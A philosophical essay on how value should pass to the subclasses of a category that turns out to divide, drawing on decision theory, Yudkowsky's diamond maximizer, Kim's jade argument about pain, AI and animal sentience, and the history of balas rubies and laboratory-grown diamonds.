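
Suppose that 90 percent of Cs are As, worth 10 each, and the other 10 percent are Bs, worth nothing. Then a C is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average. Someone who knows only this average and the proportions can't work out the values of A and B, because many pairs of values give the same average. For example, A might be worth 8 and B 18, or A nothing and B 90.

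The union rule assigns 9 to both subclasses. This is the only pair of values that averages 9 whatever the proportions are, which is convenient for an agent that doesn't know them. So the agent will also keep expecting 9 per item after the proportions change.

The rule gives the correct total as long as the mix of As and Bs stays the same. Among 1,000 Cs, it overrates the 100 Bs by 900 in total and underrates the 900 As by the same amount, so the total is still 9,000. But once the agent can tell A from B, it can also choose between them. If it has a budget of 300, and an A costs 3 and a B costs 1, it makes 300 Bs because it values both at 9. It counts the Bs as worth 2,700, but they are worth nothing. With the same money it could have made 100 As, worth 1,000.

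Before the discovery, the same agent would have bought Cs in the usual mix at an average cost of 2.80, getting about 107 items worth about 964 in total. Learning a true distinction therefore reduced the value it delivered from about 964 to 0.

The rule can work even if A and B are not equally valuable. Here a B takes a third of the resources of an A, so making Bs is the right decision whenever a B is worth more than a third of an A. If Bs had taken more resources than As, the agent would have made As and done no harm. The danger comes from subclasses that take few resources to produce and are worth very little, because an agent following the rule will produce them in quantity.

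An agent that doesn't know how the value divides between A and B can also keep to the old mix. If the old valuation was correct for the mix as a whole, nine As for every B average 9 per item, whether the true values are 10 and 0 or 8 and 18. The agent gives up any gain from choosing the better kind, but it avoids the loss in the example.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give conditions under which an agent can expect such a gain. They use Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to study an agent that is unsure of its own values and can divide an option into finer ones before it acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they find that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so giving the seeds to one and the rind to the other suits both of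 them better than dividing the orange had seemed to.

London and Mohseni prove that refining the best option has a strictly positive expected value if it uses no resources, the agent thinks the option's parts might differ in value, and the agent's present valuation of the whole equals the average it expects to find after refining. This is because the better of two parts is worth at least as much as their average, and more if their values differ, and an agent that can tell them apart can take the better one. When each refinement uses a fixed amount of resources and the gains shrink over time, the agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is worth at least those resources.

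The theorem assumes that the agent learns both the distinction between the parts and what they are worth, but an agent that applies the union rule learns only the distinction. If the arborist had given every way of dividing the orange the old value of "divide it", he would not have cared whether he got the seeds or the rind.

Their refinement reflection principle constrains the value of the whole but only loosely restricts the values of the parts. An agent that values C at 9 may think that A and B will prove to be worth 10 and 0, or 8 and 18, or 9 and 9. It may even think that their average will be 7 or 11, as long as the possible averages, weighted by their probabilities, come to 9.

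### Growing awareness

Decision theorists have studied refinement as one form of "growing awareness", in which someone thinks of possibilities they had never considered. Most of this work concerns probabilities. Its best-known principle, from Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), is that old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when new ones are added. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, which rules possibilities out and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

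Karni and Vierø define a state as a complete list of which consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third act, there are eight, and each old state has become a pair of new ones, since the third act could have either consequence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) calls this refinement and contrasts it with expansion, in which the agent adds states outside the old set. Under reverse Bayesianism, if one old state was twice as likely as another, its pair is now twice as likely as the other's pair. Karni and Vierø say that their theory does not predict how the probability divides within a pair.

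Under one of the theory's axioms, the agent's ranking of gambles over the old consequences does not change as its awareness grows, so each consequence keeps its utility. When a state splits in two, each old act has the same consequence in both halves, so for those acts both halves have the old state's value. This is a kind of union rule, but it holds by construction, because the agent cares only about consequences and the consequences never divide. The theory does not cover an agent that discovers that one of its consequences was really two.

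According to London and Mohseni, Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) likewise keeps the old probability ratios when a proposition divides. They also describe two principles that Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson proposed in 2021. The first is that people's present degrees of belief should match those they expect to have after their awareness grows. The second is that people should not expect their preference rankings to change. The second principle restricts only what people may expect beforehand, so someone who then discovers that B is worthless has not violated it.

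Anna Mahtani has raised a problem for reverse Bayesianism itself. A guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. As far as he knows, only the landlord and one tenant, Bob, live there. Suppose he thinks the two are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to him that there may be a second tenant. If he keeps the old ratio between "Bob is singing" and "the landlord is singing", Bob and the landlord stay equally likely. If he instead keeps the old ratio between "a tenant is singing" and "the landlord is singing", the tenants together are as likely as the landlord. He can keep both ratios only if he is certain that the second tenant is not the singer.

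A similar problem arises for values in cases of late arrival. When the cook knew only one species of pepper-cap, he could have said that he loved that species or that he loved pepper-caps, and the two statements would have amounted to the same thing. Once the trader brought him the other species, the statements differed, and nothing in his earlier attitude settles which one described it correctly.

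Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, goes further than the others on values, because he allows outcomes to divide as well as states. An agent might start with the outcome "rich" and later distinguish "very rich" from "moderately rich". Dietrich uses six axioms to derive rules for revising both probabilities and utilities. The utilities of undivided outcomes stay the same except for a possible change of scale, like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The rules do not specify the utilities of the parts of a divided outcome.

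They do not even require the old value to lie between the values of the parts. An agent that valued C at 9 could afterwards value A at 5 and B at 3. In the reverse case, an agent merges two outcomes and values the result above both, which Dietrich calls a violation of dynamic dominance. He can exclude this only by also assuming that the agent values each coarse outcome as if it already knew the finer outcomes inside it and had averaged their values. He calls such agents "classical" and doubts that they are realistic, since an agent able to average over the finer outcomes should also have been able to think of them.

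None of these principles requires the parts to have equal value. At most, they require the average value of the parts to equal the old value of the whole, and the union rule is one of many ways to satisfy that requirement.

### The diamond maximizer

In AI alignment research, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) approached the same question through a thought experiment. In *Diamond maximizer*, he asked how one could specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, if computing power were no obstacle. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define: carbon atoms each covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If the problem is hard even for diamond, the complexity of human values can't be the only cause.

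The companion page *Ontology identification* explains how a reasonable attempt to build a diamond-making agent could fail. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they build an agent that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclear and quantum effects, this agent can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. It then tries to make diamonds in the world outside that computer, and nobody can say what it would do in our world.

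A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons and go on making diamonds. *Ontology identification* calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That is a little unfair to de Blanc, who did propose a method, although it would be no use for a model the size of a universe.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. Its main example is an imaginary species that values warmth in the world for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could despair because heat doesn't exist as a basic thing, or accept that heat was always this motion and go on valuing it.

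Arbital also considers a disjunctive case, in which these people had lumped together the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers as valuable "warmth". By default, both physical kinds would inherit the value, which is the union rule. Arbital adds that further reasoning might change how people feel about one of the two, and that it may then be less obvious which kind should inherit the value.

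The argument for the default is much weaker in this second case. Arbital mainly argues that it makes little sense to end up valuing nothing at all, as someone who insisted on basic heat would. That is a good reason for the value to survive somewhere. But if people kept valuing fireplaces and stopped valuing chili peppers, they would still value something, so this argument gives them no reason to keep valuing the peppers. The example even suggests that they should stop. These people want the world to be warm and would not be satisfied with merely feeling warm, and a chili pepper makes the mouth feel hot without heating it.

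Arbital offers another test that works better for splits, which is to ask what people would have come to value if they had always known the facts. Someone who grew up knowing how chili peppers work would probably have liked them for other reasons and never counted them as a source of warmth. The test does not favour the union rule or any of its rivals in general. Its weakness is that it requires a good deal of guesswork about people who never existed.

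Isotopes are the clearest case of a split in the diamond problem. All carbon nuclei have six protons, but carbon-12 has six neutrons, carbon-13 seven and carbon-14 eight. Yudkowsky knew about isotopes, so he could apply the union rule in advance by defining diamond to include nuclei with "any number of neutrons". *Ontology identification* considers an agent whose makers did not know about isotopes, and treats the status of carbon-14 as an open question. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The page compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same architecture as human ones but smaller frontal cortexes. Learning more physics or neuroscience would not settle either question, because someone has to decide what the old category was for.

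The two rarer isotopes also differ in how people have met them. About one carbon atom in ninety is carbon-13, so everyone who has ever admired a diamond was admiring some carbon-13 as well. That is mixed experience, and it supports extending the value. Natural diamonds are so old that any carbon-14 they once contained has decayed, so a diamond made of carbon-14 would be a late arrival. (Buyers of real diamonds have had to deal with a different late arrival, the stone grown in a laboratory.)

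Even with the union rule written into its goal, the maximizer would treat the isotopes differently. Yudkowsky measures success by the total time that carbon atoms spend in diamond. Carbon-14 decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years, so an atom of it would contribute only a few thousand years on average, while a carbon-12 atom could stay in place indefinitely. An agent can thus give two subclasses the same final value and still have good instrumental reasons to prefer one.

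*Ontology identification* suggests that the agent first attach the goal to the clear cases, such as carbon-12, then identify the cases that the definition does not settle and ask its programmers about them. The page advises against having the agent instead assign a probability to each possible interpretation and maximize the weighted average. With the budget of 300, an agent that gave even odds to "only A counts, at 10" and "A and B both count, at 9" would value an A at 9.5 and a B at 4.5. Because a B costs a third as much, the agent would still make 300 Bs.

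The page notes that asking the programmers may fail too, because the agent's concept of a programmer also belongs to its old ontology. If it has defined programmers as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, it may no longer be able to find any. Even if it can find them, they may need time to decide. Until they do, a diamond maximizer could use carbon with the isotopes in their natural proportions, which is the mix people had in mind when they valued diamond.

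## Pain in unlike bodies and machines

Carbon-12 and carbon-13 differ by one neutron, so someone who values diamond has little trouble valuing diamonds made of either. The states that people call pain may have much less in common. Human pain depends on a human brain, and an octopus's pain on a nervous system with a very different layout. A machine's pain, if any exists, would depend on circuits. Almost everyone agrees that pain is bad, but if pain turns out to be several different kinds of state, as jade turned out to be two minerals, it is unclear which of them are bad.

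Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, used the example of jade to argue that pain does divide into subclasses. He asked whether there can be a single science of pain and did not discuss its badness. But he had to work out when experience with one subclass is evidence about another, the problem the second cook faced when the trader brought him an unfamiliar pepper-cap.

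### One role, many mechanisms

In the 1950s and 1960s some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Putnam pointed out in 1967 that defenders of this view had to find one physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs all share when in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He thought it very unlikely that such a state exists.

His alternative, functionalism, identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the usual sketch for pain, in which injury causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is in pain, a desire for relief, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the wound. Whatever internal state has these causes and effects in a creature "realizes" pain in that creature. Pain is multiply realizable if different physical states could realize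 it in different creatures, much as mousetraps of different designs all catch mice.

By the 1990s most philosophers of mind believed that multiple realizability made psychology an independent science, with laws that nobody could reduce to physics or neuroscience. Kim argued that if pain is multiply realizable, which he did not dispute, psychology breaks up into several sciences.

### The green jade argument

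Kim starts from the generalization that jade is green. This is false, since the most admired nephrite was nearly white, but it works as an example. Before anyone knew that jade was two minerals, millions of green samples would have seemed to support the generalization. Suppose someone then checks the records and finds that all the samples were jadeite. They still support "jadeite is green", but they are not evidence about the color of nephrite.

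A generalization is projectible when its observed instances are evidence about the next one. "Everyone in this room is a first-born or an only child" is not projectible. A visitor can confirm it by asking everybody, but if there are ten people, the first nine answers give no reason to expect that the tenth person will also fit the description. Kim concludes that "jade is green" is not projectible either, because it is two generalizations joined by "and".

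Suppose a collector gives "all jadeite is green" and "all nephrite is green" a probability of one half each, and thinks that neither has any bearing on the other. "All jade is green" then has a probability of one quarter. After seeing a million green pieces of jadeite, she is nearly certain that all jadeite is green, so her probability for "all jade is green" rises to about one half. It rises only because the samples have almost ruled out jadeite that isn't green, and her probability for "all nephrite is green" is still one half.

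This depends on the samples coming from one mineral. If the records had included many samples of both minerals, as when experience is mixed, the collector would have had good evidence about each.

Kim also offers a short proof that people cannot in general project over disjunctions. Suppose they could:

1. Observers have seen a great many Fs, all of them G, and so have confirmed "all Fs are G".
2. Every F is also "an F or an H", so the same observations confirm "everything that is an F or an H is G".
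3. That statement implies "all Hs are G".
4. Whatever a well-confirmed statement implies is itself well confirmed, so the observers have confirmed that all Hs are G without ever seeing an H.

H can be anything. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, imagines 50,000 patients with arthritis whom ibuprofen has helped. Each patient has "arthritis or lupus", so free projection would make their records evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives a more striking example, in which the fact that no sexually active man becomes pregnant would confirm that no sexually active woman does.

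An obvious objection to the proof is that it would also rule out projecting "all emeralds are green". Every emerald is either African or non-African, so this too is two generalizations joined by "and", yet nobody thinks that stops gemologists from projecting it. Kim replies that grouping things with "or" is fine when they are alike in the ways that matter. African and non-African emeralds are alike in those ways and so form a single kind, while jadeite and nephrite are not.

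The reply is reasonable, but it means the proof alone isn't enough to identify the bad disjunctions. Someone first has to know whether the two subclasses are similar enough, which depends on facts about minerals or nervous systems.

### From jade to pain

Kim supposes that one physical state realizes pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. He then considers a possible law of psychology, that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose experiments have thoroughly confirmed this law in humans. It holds in humans because of how their brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so the human results give no reason to expect that such pains cause anxiety in Martians.

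A functionalist might answer that pain is a single, more abstract property, that of having some state that plays the role of pain. Kim thinks this only hides the disjunction. If exactly three states play the role, then having a state that plays it is the same as having the first, the second or the third. Block illustrates the point with sleeping drugs. Secobarbital and diazepam both put people to sleep but are chemically different. If a laboratory tested only secobarbital and found that every sample caused cancer, it would have learned very little about diazepam, even though "sleeping drug" sounds like one property.

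Kim's second argument starts from the claim that scientists sort things into kinds by what those things can cause. A particular pain can cause only what the physical state realizing it can cause, since any further power would have appeared by magic. The physical states that realize pain in humans and Martians have different causal powers, so he concludes that human and Martian pains must belong to different scientific kinds.

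Kim concludes that there can be a science of human pain and a science of Martian pain, but no science of pain as such. He doesn't deny that people are in pain. He compares pain to jade and tables, which exist even though there are no laws about tables. If individual people's nervous systems differed greatly, each person's pain would need its own science. Kim thinks humans are similar enough to share one, but on his account that similarity is just good luck.

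### Fodor and McClamrock

Kim's main target was Jerry Fodor, who had defended the independence of psychology since the 1970s. Fodor replied to Kim in *Special sciences* (1997). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fodor distinguishes merely disjunctive properties, such as being jade, from multiply realized properties, such as being in pain, and holds that only the multiply realized ones are projectible.

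As Block reports it, the list for jade is closed because nothing but jadeite and nephrite could have been jade, whereas the list for pain is open because silicon pains are possible even if none exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor adds that scientists look for the strongest generalization their evidence allows, and a law about pain is stronger than a law about an unfinished list of physical states.

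It is doubtful that this achieves much. Block thinks an open list, which anything might join, helps Kim because it is even less likely than a list of two to support projection. The Internet Encyclopedia observes that a preference about method can't rule out disjunctive laws. Fodor does show that people define pain differently from jade, but a definition that allows for silicon pains is not evidence of what those pains would be like.

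Existing sciences give Fodor stronger support. One of his examples is Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives good money out of circulation. The law seems to hold whether money is made of metal, paper or electronic records, though Fodor admitted that he didn't know why such different materials should produce the same regularity. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, finds it immensely implausible that laws of this sort hold over and above the laws of physics. He also describes a more modest view, on which economists and psychologists pick out patterns that physics produces and that matter to people. This view is enough for projection, because a pattern is evidence about any new case that belongs to it, whatever produced the pattern.

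In *Emergence Unscathed*, a short reply from 1993, McClamrock attacks the argument about causes. Kim says that pains with different physical bases must belong to different kinds. McClamrock points out that this is true but harmless if it means only that some way of classifying causes separates them. Kim needs the stronger claim that every way of classifying causes separates them, which is false. Astronomers classify orbiting bodies by mass, position and movement and ignore their chemistry, which doesn't commit them to anything supernatural. A variable in a computer program remains the same variable even if it moves from memory to disk and back while the program runs.

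McClamrock readily concedes that jade is not a scientific kind, calling it a "degenerate case" with none of the complexity of real ones. His objection defeats Kim's claim to have shown that pain could not be a scientific kind, but it does not show that pain is one. To show that, someone would have to find what human and Martian pains share, as planets and comets share mass.

### Which features carry over

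Block asks which features of pain can be projected, which is more useful than a yes or no. A real thing, unlike a talking teacup in a Disney film, needs a good deal of structure before it can think. Nature therefore limits how evolution, learning or design can produce something that thinks or feels pain, and features that arise within those limits should recur in creatures with different physical make-ups. For example, the psychologist Roger Shepard found that the tendency to generalize from one stimulus to another falls off along the same exponential curve for pigeons judging colours and people judging Morse code. Block would expect the same curve in the next evolved creature too.

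Other features of pain are accidents of a particular mechanism. In the Second World War, airmen in unpressurized planes felt pain in teeth that dentists had once treated without local anaesthetic. We have no reason to expect this of Martians. So Block thinks that whether pain is projectible depends on the feature and is a matter of degree. He even thinks that a million green pieces of jadeite give slight reason to expect nephrite to be green, since two stones that are alike in one way are a little more likely to be alike in another.

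He warns, however, that it is easy to invent evolutionary reasons. A woman running from a bear with a sprained ankle would do better to forget the ankle, even though it seems obvious that the distraction of pain helps people attend to an injury. Nobody knows which features of human pain evolution selected and which are by-products. Block also deliberately leaves consciousness out of his reply to Kim, so his reply leaves open whether any creature with pain would have the painful feeling itself or whether that feeling is peculiar to nervous systems like ours.

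Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, is closer to Kim. Jadeite and nephrite share many properties, she says, but for different reasons, so when an inference from one to the other is true, it is true by luck. She thinks that human, ape, Martian and robot psychology are necessarily different sciences. But she also recognizes historical kinds, such as biological species, whose members resemble one another because of their history.

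Shared evolutionary history is a reason to treat animals differently from Martians. Humans and other mammals inherited many of their pain mechanisms from common ancestors, which would explain a similarity between their pains. Martians and robots share no such ancestor with us.

Animal pains may also be less varied than Putnam supposed. The philosopher John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice use the same molecular pathway to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale object that philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes it seem inevitable that the same pain will occur in many different brain states. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* concludes that the evidence for multiple realization is much weaker than Fodor assumed. If these critics are right about pain, human and reptilian pain may be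 more like African and non-African emeralds than like jadeite and nephrite. That would support extending concern to reptiles, but not to machines, which have none of these molecules.

### From a science of pain to its badness

We can apply this argument to value by replacing "jade is green" with "pain is bad". If all the pains anyone has had good reason to call bad were human, is that evidence that a physically different state that plays the same role in a Martian is bad too?

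A collector who wonders about the colour of nephrite can look at a piece. Someone who already knew everything else about the Martian's state could not make a further observation to see whether it was bad, because its badness depends on its other features. To judge whether it is bad, one must know which feature makes human pain bad and whether the Martian's state has that feature. Kim's argument applies to the second question, which is a factual one on which human samples may be poor evidence, but no number of samples would settle the first.

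People can give things the same value without thinking that they form a scientific kind. Cyanide and snake venom kill in different ways, and a sensible parent locks both away. Likewise, pain as such may be bad even if there is no science of pain as such. But a legitimate evaluative grouping can still leave open what belongs in it. The parent needed separate evidence that each substance was dangerous, because learning that cyanide kills was no help with the venom.

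### Feeling, role and biology

Kim considers what all pains might have in common. On one view, they all hurt. On the functionalist view, they all play the same role, and if their physical bases differ as much as he supposes, they have nothing else internal in common. Pain might therefore be thought bad because it hurts, because of the role it plays, or because of its physical basis, and these grounds extend to different creatures.

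If pain is bad because of the role it plays in a creature's life, then every realizer of pain is bad, because a state counts as a realizer only if it plays that role. The union rule is then correct by definition, and nobody has to infer anything about Martians from humans.

It is hard to say which part of the role is bad, because much of what pain does is useful. Block mentions that people who cannot feel pain fail to shift their limbs when they should, and have medical problems as a result. The bad part must be something narrower, perhaps that the creature strongly wants the state to stop. It also matters how much detail the role includes. A robot vacuum cleaner that detects a damaged wheel, backs away and requests a repair has a state that plays a very simple version of the role. A role that includes dread of the next injury may leave out lobsters and newborn babies. The philosopher Lawrence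 Shapiro says that what all the very different realizers of a function have in common tends to be "numbingly dull", such as the fact that all eyes are for seeing. A role simple enough for every realizer to play might include too little to make anything bad.

Most people would probably say instead that pain is bad because it hurts. In that case every realizer that hurts is bad, whatever its physical make-up, but a state might play the role of pain without hurting, so someone has to find out which realizers hurt. The evidence is thin, since each of us has felt only our own pain. The inference to other people is about as safe as such inferences get, because they share our biology and behaviour. It is weaker for a fish, and weaker still for a machine that shares only the role. Behaviour is an especially poor guide for language models, because they learned to write about pain from people who had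 felt it and could produce the same sentences whether or not anything hurt.

Finally, biology is more plausible as evidence that a creature feels something than as the reason its feeling matters. If pain were bad because of its biological nature, the badness would extend only to animals with similar nerves, which would exclude Martians and machines without further inquiry. But people knew that pain was bad long before they had heard of neurons, and a doctor who discovered that her patient's pain depended on some unusual chemistry would still treat it. Nor is the biology enough to make something bad. McClamrock stresses that the same physical part can do different jobs in different surroundings, and pain fibres firing in a laboratory dish presumably hurt nobody.

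### Cases that the concept may not settle

In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), the philosopher David Papineau argued that the question whether a very different creature is conscious may have no definite answer. He believes that conscious states are physical, and that we think about them with concepts we get from having those states ourselves. In humans, the role of pain and the material that plays it always occur together, so a concept formed this way may never have been precise enough to refer to only one of them. A silicon duplicate of a person would have the role without the material. On Papineau's view, someone could know everything about how the duplicate worked and still find nothing that settled whether it was in pain.

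The cook who had known only one species of pepper-cap faced a similar indefiniteness, but most people find it much harder to accept about pain. They feel that the duplicate either is in pain or isn't, and that if it is, the duplicate itself has no doubt about it. Anyone who thinks painful feelings are something over and above the physical facts will agree. Papineau answers that this sense of a further fact is a very persistent illusion.

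If he is right, the concept of pain is indefinite when applied to the machine, and more evidence will not settle whether the machine is in pain. People who were merely ignorant could assign a probability to its being in pain and revise it as evidence came in, but here they have to decide how to treat the machine. Calling its state "pain" would not settle that decision, just as calling jadeite "jade" did not give Chinese buyers a reason to pay more for it.

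### Dividing sentience into parts

Recent work on animals and AI often divides sentience into several capacities. A human being has many of these at once and another creature might have only some, whereas a piece of jade is normally one mineral or the other. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton distinguished five dimensions: how rich a creature's perception is, how rich its positive and negative feelings are, how unified its experience is at one moment, how well that experience connects over time, and how aware the creature is of itself. They argued that species differ along all five, so nobody can rank animals on a single scale from less to more conscious.

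*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, treats consciousness and what it calls robust agency as separate possible grounds for moral concern about AI systems. Robust agency is roughly the ability to pursue one's own goals in a sophisticated way. Adult humans have both, but an AI system might plan and reflect without feeling anything.

The union rule does badly when a concept divides into parts like those on Birch, Schnell and Clayton's list. It would give rich perception alone the value that people used to give to sentience as a whole. But a creature could see a thousand shades of green without minding anything that happened to it, and then it would be odd to worry about its suffering. Past experience is also little help in dividing the value among the parts, because people have met them all together and can't tell which ones gave sentience its value.

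Henry Shevlin calls a related difficulty the specificity problem. Scientists develop theories of consciousness by studying humans, then must decide how much of the human detail a creature or machine must share to count as conscious. Almost nothing but a human qualifies if they require all of it, while some quite simple machines qualify if they require very little. Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about coarse and fine descriptions applies here too, but here a bad choice might leave an animal without an anaesthetic.

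Birch's *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) warns that millions of people may come to mistakenly credit chatbots with human-like feelings because the systems imitate people so well, and that some AI system might become conscious in a way so alien that nobody recognizes it. The behaviour that persuades the public would be poor evidence of feelings in chatbots, and a system with an alien form of consciousness might not show it.

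### The two mistakes

Medicine has neglected sufferers before. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they were wary of the drugs' risks and partly because many doctors believed that newborns' nervous systems were too immature to feel pain. When the babies cried and struggled, the doctors put this down to reflex. Behaviour can occur without feeling, but the doctors were far too confident about which nervous systems could suffer.

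A small probability of suffering can justify a precaution. If there is a one in ten chance that a crab suffers when a cook boils it alive, then stunning it first is worth a tenth of what it would be worth if the crab certainly suffered. If suffering is at all serious, that is still enough to justify stunning the crab, which takes little effort. The cook can conclude this without deciding whether crab pain and human pain belong to one kind.

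People can also care too much about a system that feels nothing. This harms people and animals who do feel, for instance if a hospital diverts money from its patients or a laboratory abandons useful research. Software can make the mistake much larger because it is easy to copy. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a program, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being able to suffer as a person does. Multiplying these numbers gives the copies as much weight as a thousand people. The company could double that figure overnight by renting more computers, and it could train the program to complain.

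Neither mistake is likely to correct itself. Those babies could not dispute their surgeons' judgment, and a program trained to complain would go on complaining whether or not it felt anything. Different protections require different amounts of evidence. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a program feels pain may be reason enough not to torment it for fun, since nobody loses much by refraining, but it would be a poor reason to take money for morphine away from a cancer ward.

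## Rubies that were spinels, and laboratory-grown diamonds

Before 1783, people prized red spinels as a sort of ruby, and several of the most famous "rubies" in royal treasuries are spinels. Since then, mineralogists have been able to tell ruby crystals from spinel crystals by measuring the angles between their faces, which is much easier than telling whether a program is in pain, because nobody has an instrument for that. Spinel lost the name "ruby" and now sells for much less than ruby, whereas jadeite took on the old name "jade" and eventually rivalled nephrite in price.

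### Balas rubies

Ruby is red corundum, an aluminium oxide (Al₂O₃). Spinel contains magnesium as well (MgAl₂O₄). Traces of chromium colour both stones red, so a jeweller judging by eye could easily confuse them, but their crystals have different shapes. In 1669 Nicolas Steno found that the faces of quartz crystals meet at the same angles whatever the size of the crystal. According to the Gemological Institute of America, the French mineralogist Jean-Baptiste Louis Romé de l'Isle extended this to other minerals with a contact goniometer, a device for measuring the angle between two faces. Corundum and spinel gave different angles, so he concluded that they were different minerals.

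Buyers had handled both stones for centuries by then, so their experience was mixed, and under the union rule spinel would have kept a ruby's value. But the old category was never uniform. The big red spinels came mainly from Badakhshan, a region now divided between Afghanistan and Tajikistan, and traders named them balas rubies after it. Emily Frontiere of the International Gem Society writes that people in Europe, the Middle East and Asia classed balas rubies as a type of ruby, but one with somewhat different properties and a different value. Jewellers called the corundum gems "oriental". Early mineralogists kept spinel among the rubies but named it separately. Exotic Mineralogy's *Spinel* includes Richard Kirwan's "Spinell & Balass Rubies" among the old names.

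So the trade had already partly drawn the line that Romé de l'Isle explained, and some of the price gap must be older than his measurements. The mistakes that lasted longest concerned a few very large stones. Jewellery Business' *A case of mistaken identity* lists one that went into the Russian imperial crown in 1762, which Romé de l'Isle himself identified as spinel, and the 352.5-carat Timur Ruby, which passed for a ruby until 1851. (A carat is a fifth of a gram.)

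Rubies now sell for far more than spinels. A Mughal necklace of eleven spinels, totaling 1,131 carats, sold for $5 million at Christie's in 2011, or about $4,400 a carat. The Sunrise Ruby, a 25.59-carat Burmese stone, sold for about $30 million in 2015, or more than a million dollars a carat. Neither is typical, since the ruby set a record and the necklace is made of antique beads, and the ratio between ordinary stones is much smaller. But part of the $5 million was for the necklace's imperial history, so the spinels alone were worth less.

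No stone looked any different after 1783, so looks can't explain why ruby costs more than spinel. Hardness explains a little of the difference, since ruby rates 9 on the Mohs scale and spinel about 8, and a ruby therefore keeps its polish longer. But spinel is hard enough for a ring. Rarity doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because dealers often describe fine red spinel as rarer than fine ruby. Many buyers probably wanted a stone that other people would recognize as the best red stone. Once experts could certify which stones were corundum, even a fine spinel no longer gave its owner that recognition. This explanation is partly a guess, and price records from the decades around 1783 would be better evidence than any argument from hardness or fashion.

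Mineralogists also grouped ruby with sapphire. In 1802 the Count de Bournon argued in *Description of the Corundum Stone, and its Varieties* that the "oriental" gems, including ruby and sapphire, were all one mineral. If jewellers had simply followed mineralogy, they would have stopped distinguishing ruby from sapphire at about the time they stopped calling spinel a ruby, but they kept the distinction. Today a stone has to be both corundum and red to count as a ruby, and spinel meets only the second condition.

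### The stone in the crown

The Black Prince's Ruby is a 170-carat red spinel at the front of Britain's Imperial State Crown, directly above the Cullinan II diamond. Historic Royal Palaces, the charity that looks after the Tower of London, tells visitors that it is not a ruby and calls it "semi-precious", but the stone has kept its place at the front.

Royal Collection Trust's *The Imperial State Crown 1937* gives the stone's traditional history. Don Pedro, King of Castile, took it from the Moorish king of Granada in about 1366 and gave it to Edward, the Black Prince, after the Battle of Nájera in 1367. Henry V wore it in his helmet at Agincourt in 1415. Later jewellers reset the stone each time they refashioned the crown.

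People value this stone as an individual object, as they do Lincoln's pen, and its worth no longer depends on its being a ruby. The union rule doesn't apply to such a value, because the rule passes value from a concept to its subclasses. If a dealer offered the Crown a true ruby of the same size and colour in exchange, the Crown would surely refuse because that ruby was never at Agincourt, even though it would be worth vastly more on the open market.

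Historical evidence can undermine a value of this kind, though mineralogical evidence cannot. The Royal Collection Trust concedes that it is difficult to prove the stone in the crown is the one in the stories, though descriptions of earlier state crowns mention a large balas. If an archivist showed that the stone reached London two centuries after Agincourt, it would lose part of what people admire in it, but it would keep its long history in the crown. Romé de l'Isle's discovery took away neither. The Timur Ruby is better documented in one respect, because it is engraved with the names of five of its owners, including the Mughal emperors Jahangir and Shah Jahan.

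### What the FTC calls a diamond

Ruby and spinel differ in composition, whereas mined and laboratory-grown diamonds are both crystallized carbon. Yudkowsky's imaginary diamond maximizer went by chemistry alone, which puts both kinds of diamond in a single class; they differ only in origin. According to SBS News' *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* (2026), a mined diamond formed underground over a billion years or more. Manufacturers make theirs in weeks, either by squeezing carbon at high pressure and temperature or by depositing it from a vapour. Buyers had formed their attachment to diamonds entirely through mined stones before laboratory-grown ones arrived.

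In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advises jewellers on how to avoid deceptive descriptions of their goods. Its 1956 definition called diamond a "natural mineral". Rapaport reported an objection from the manufacturer Diamond Foundry that lying in the earth's soil is not a necessary attribute of a diamond. The commission agreed in 2018 and dropped "natural". National Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the Jewelry Guides* (2018) quotes the commission's reasoning that mined stones were the only diamonds on the market in 1956, and that laboratory stones are also diamonds because they have essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties.

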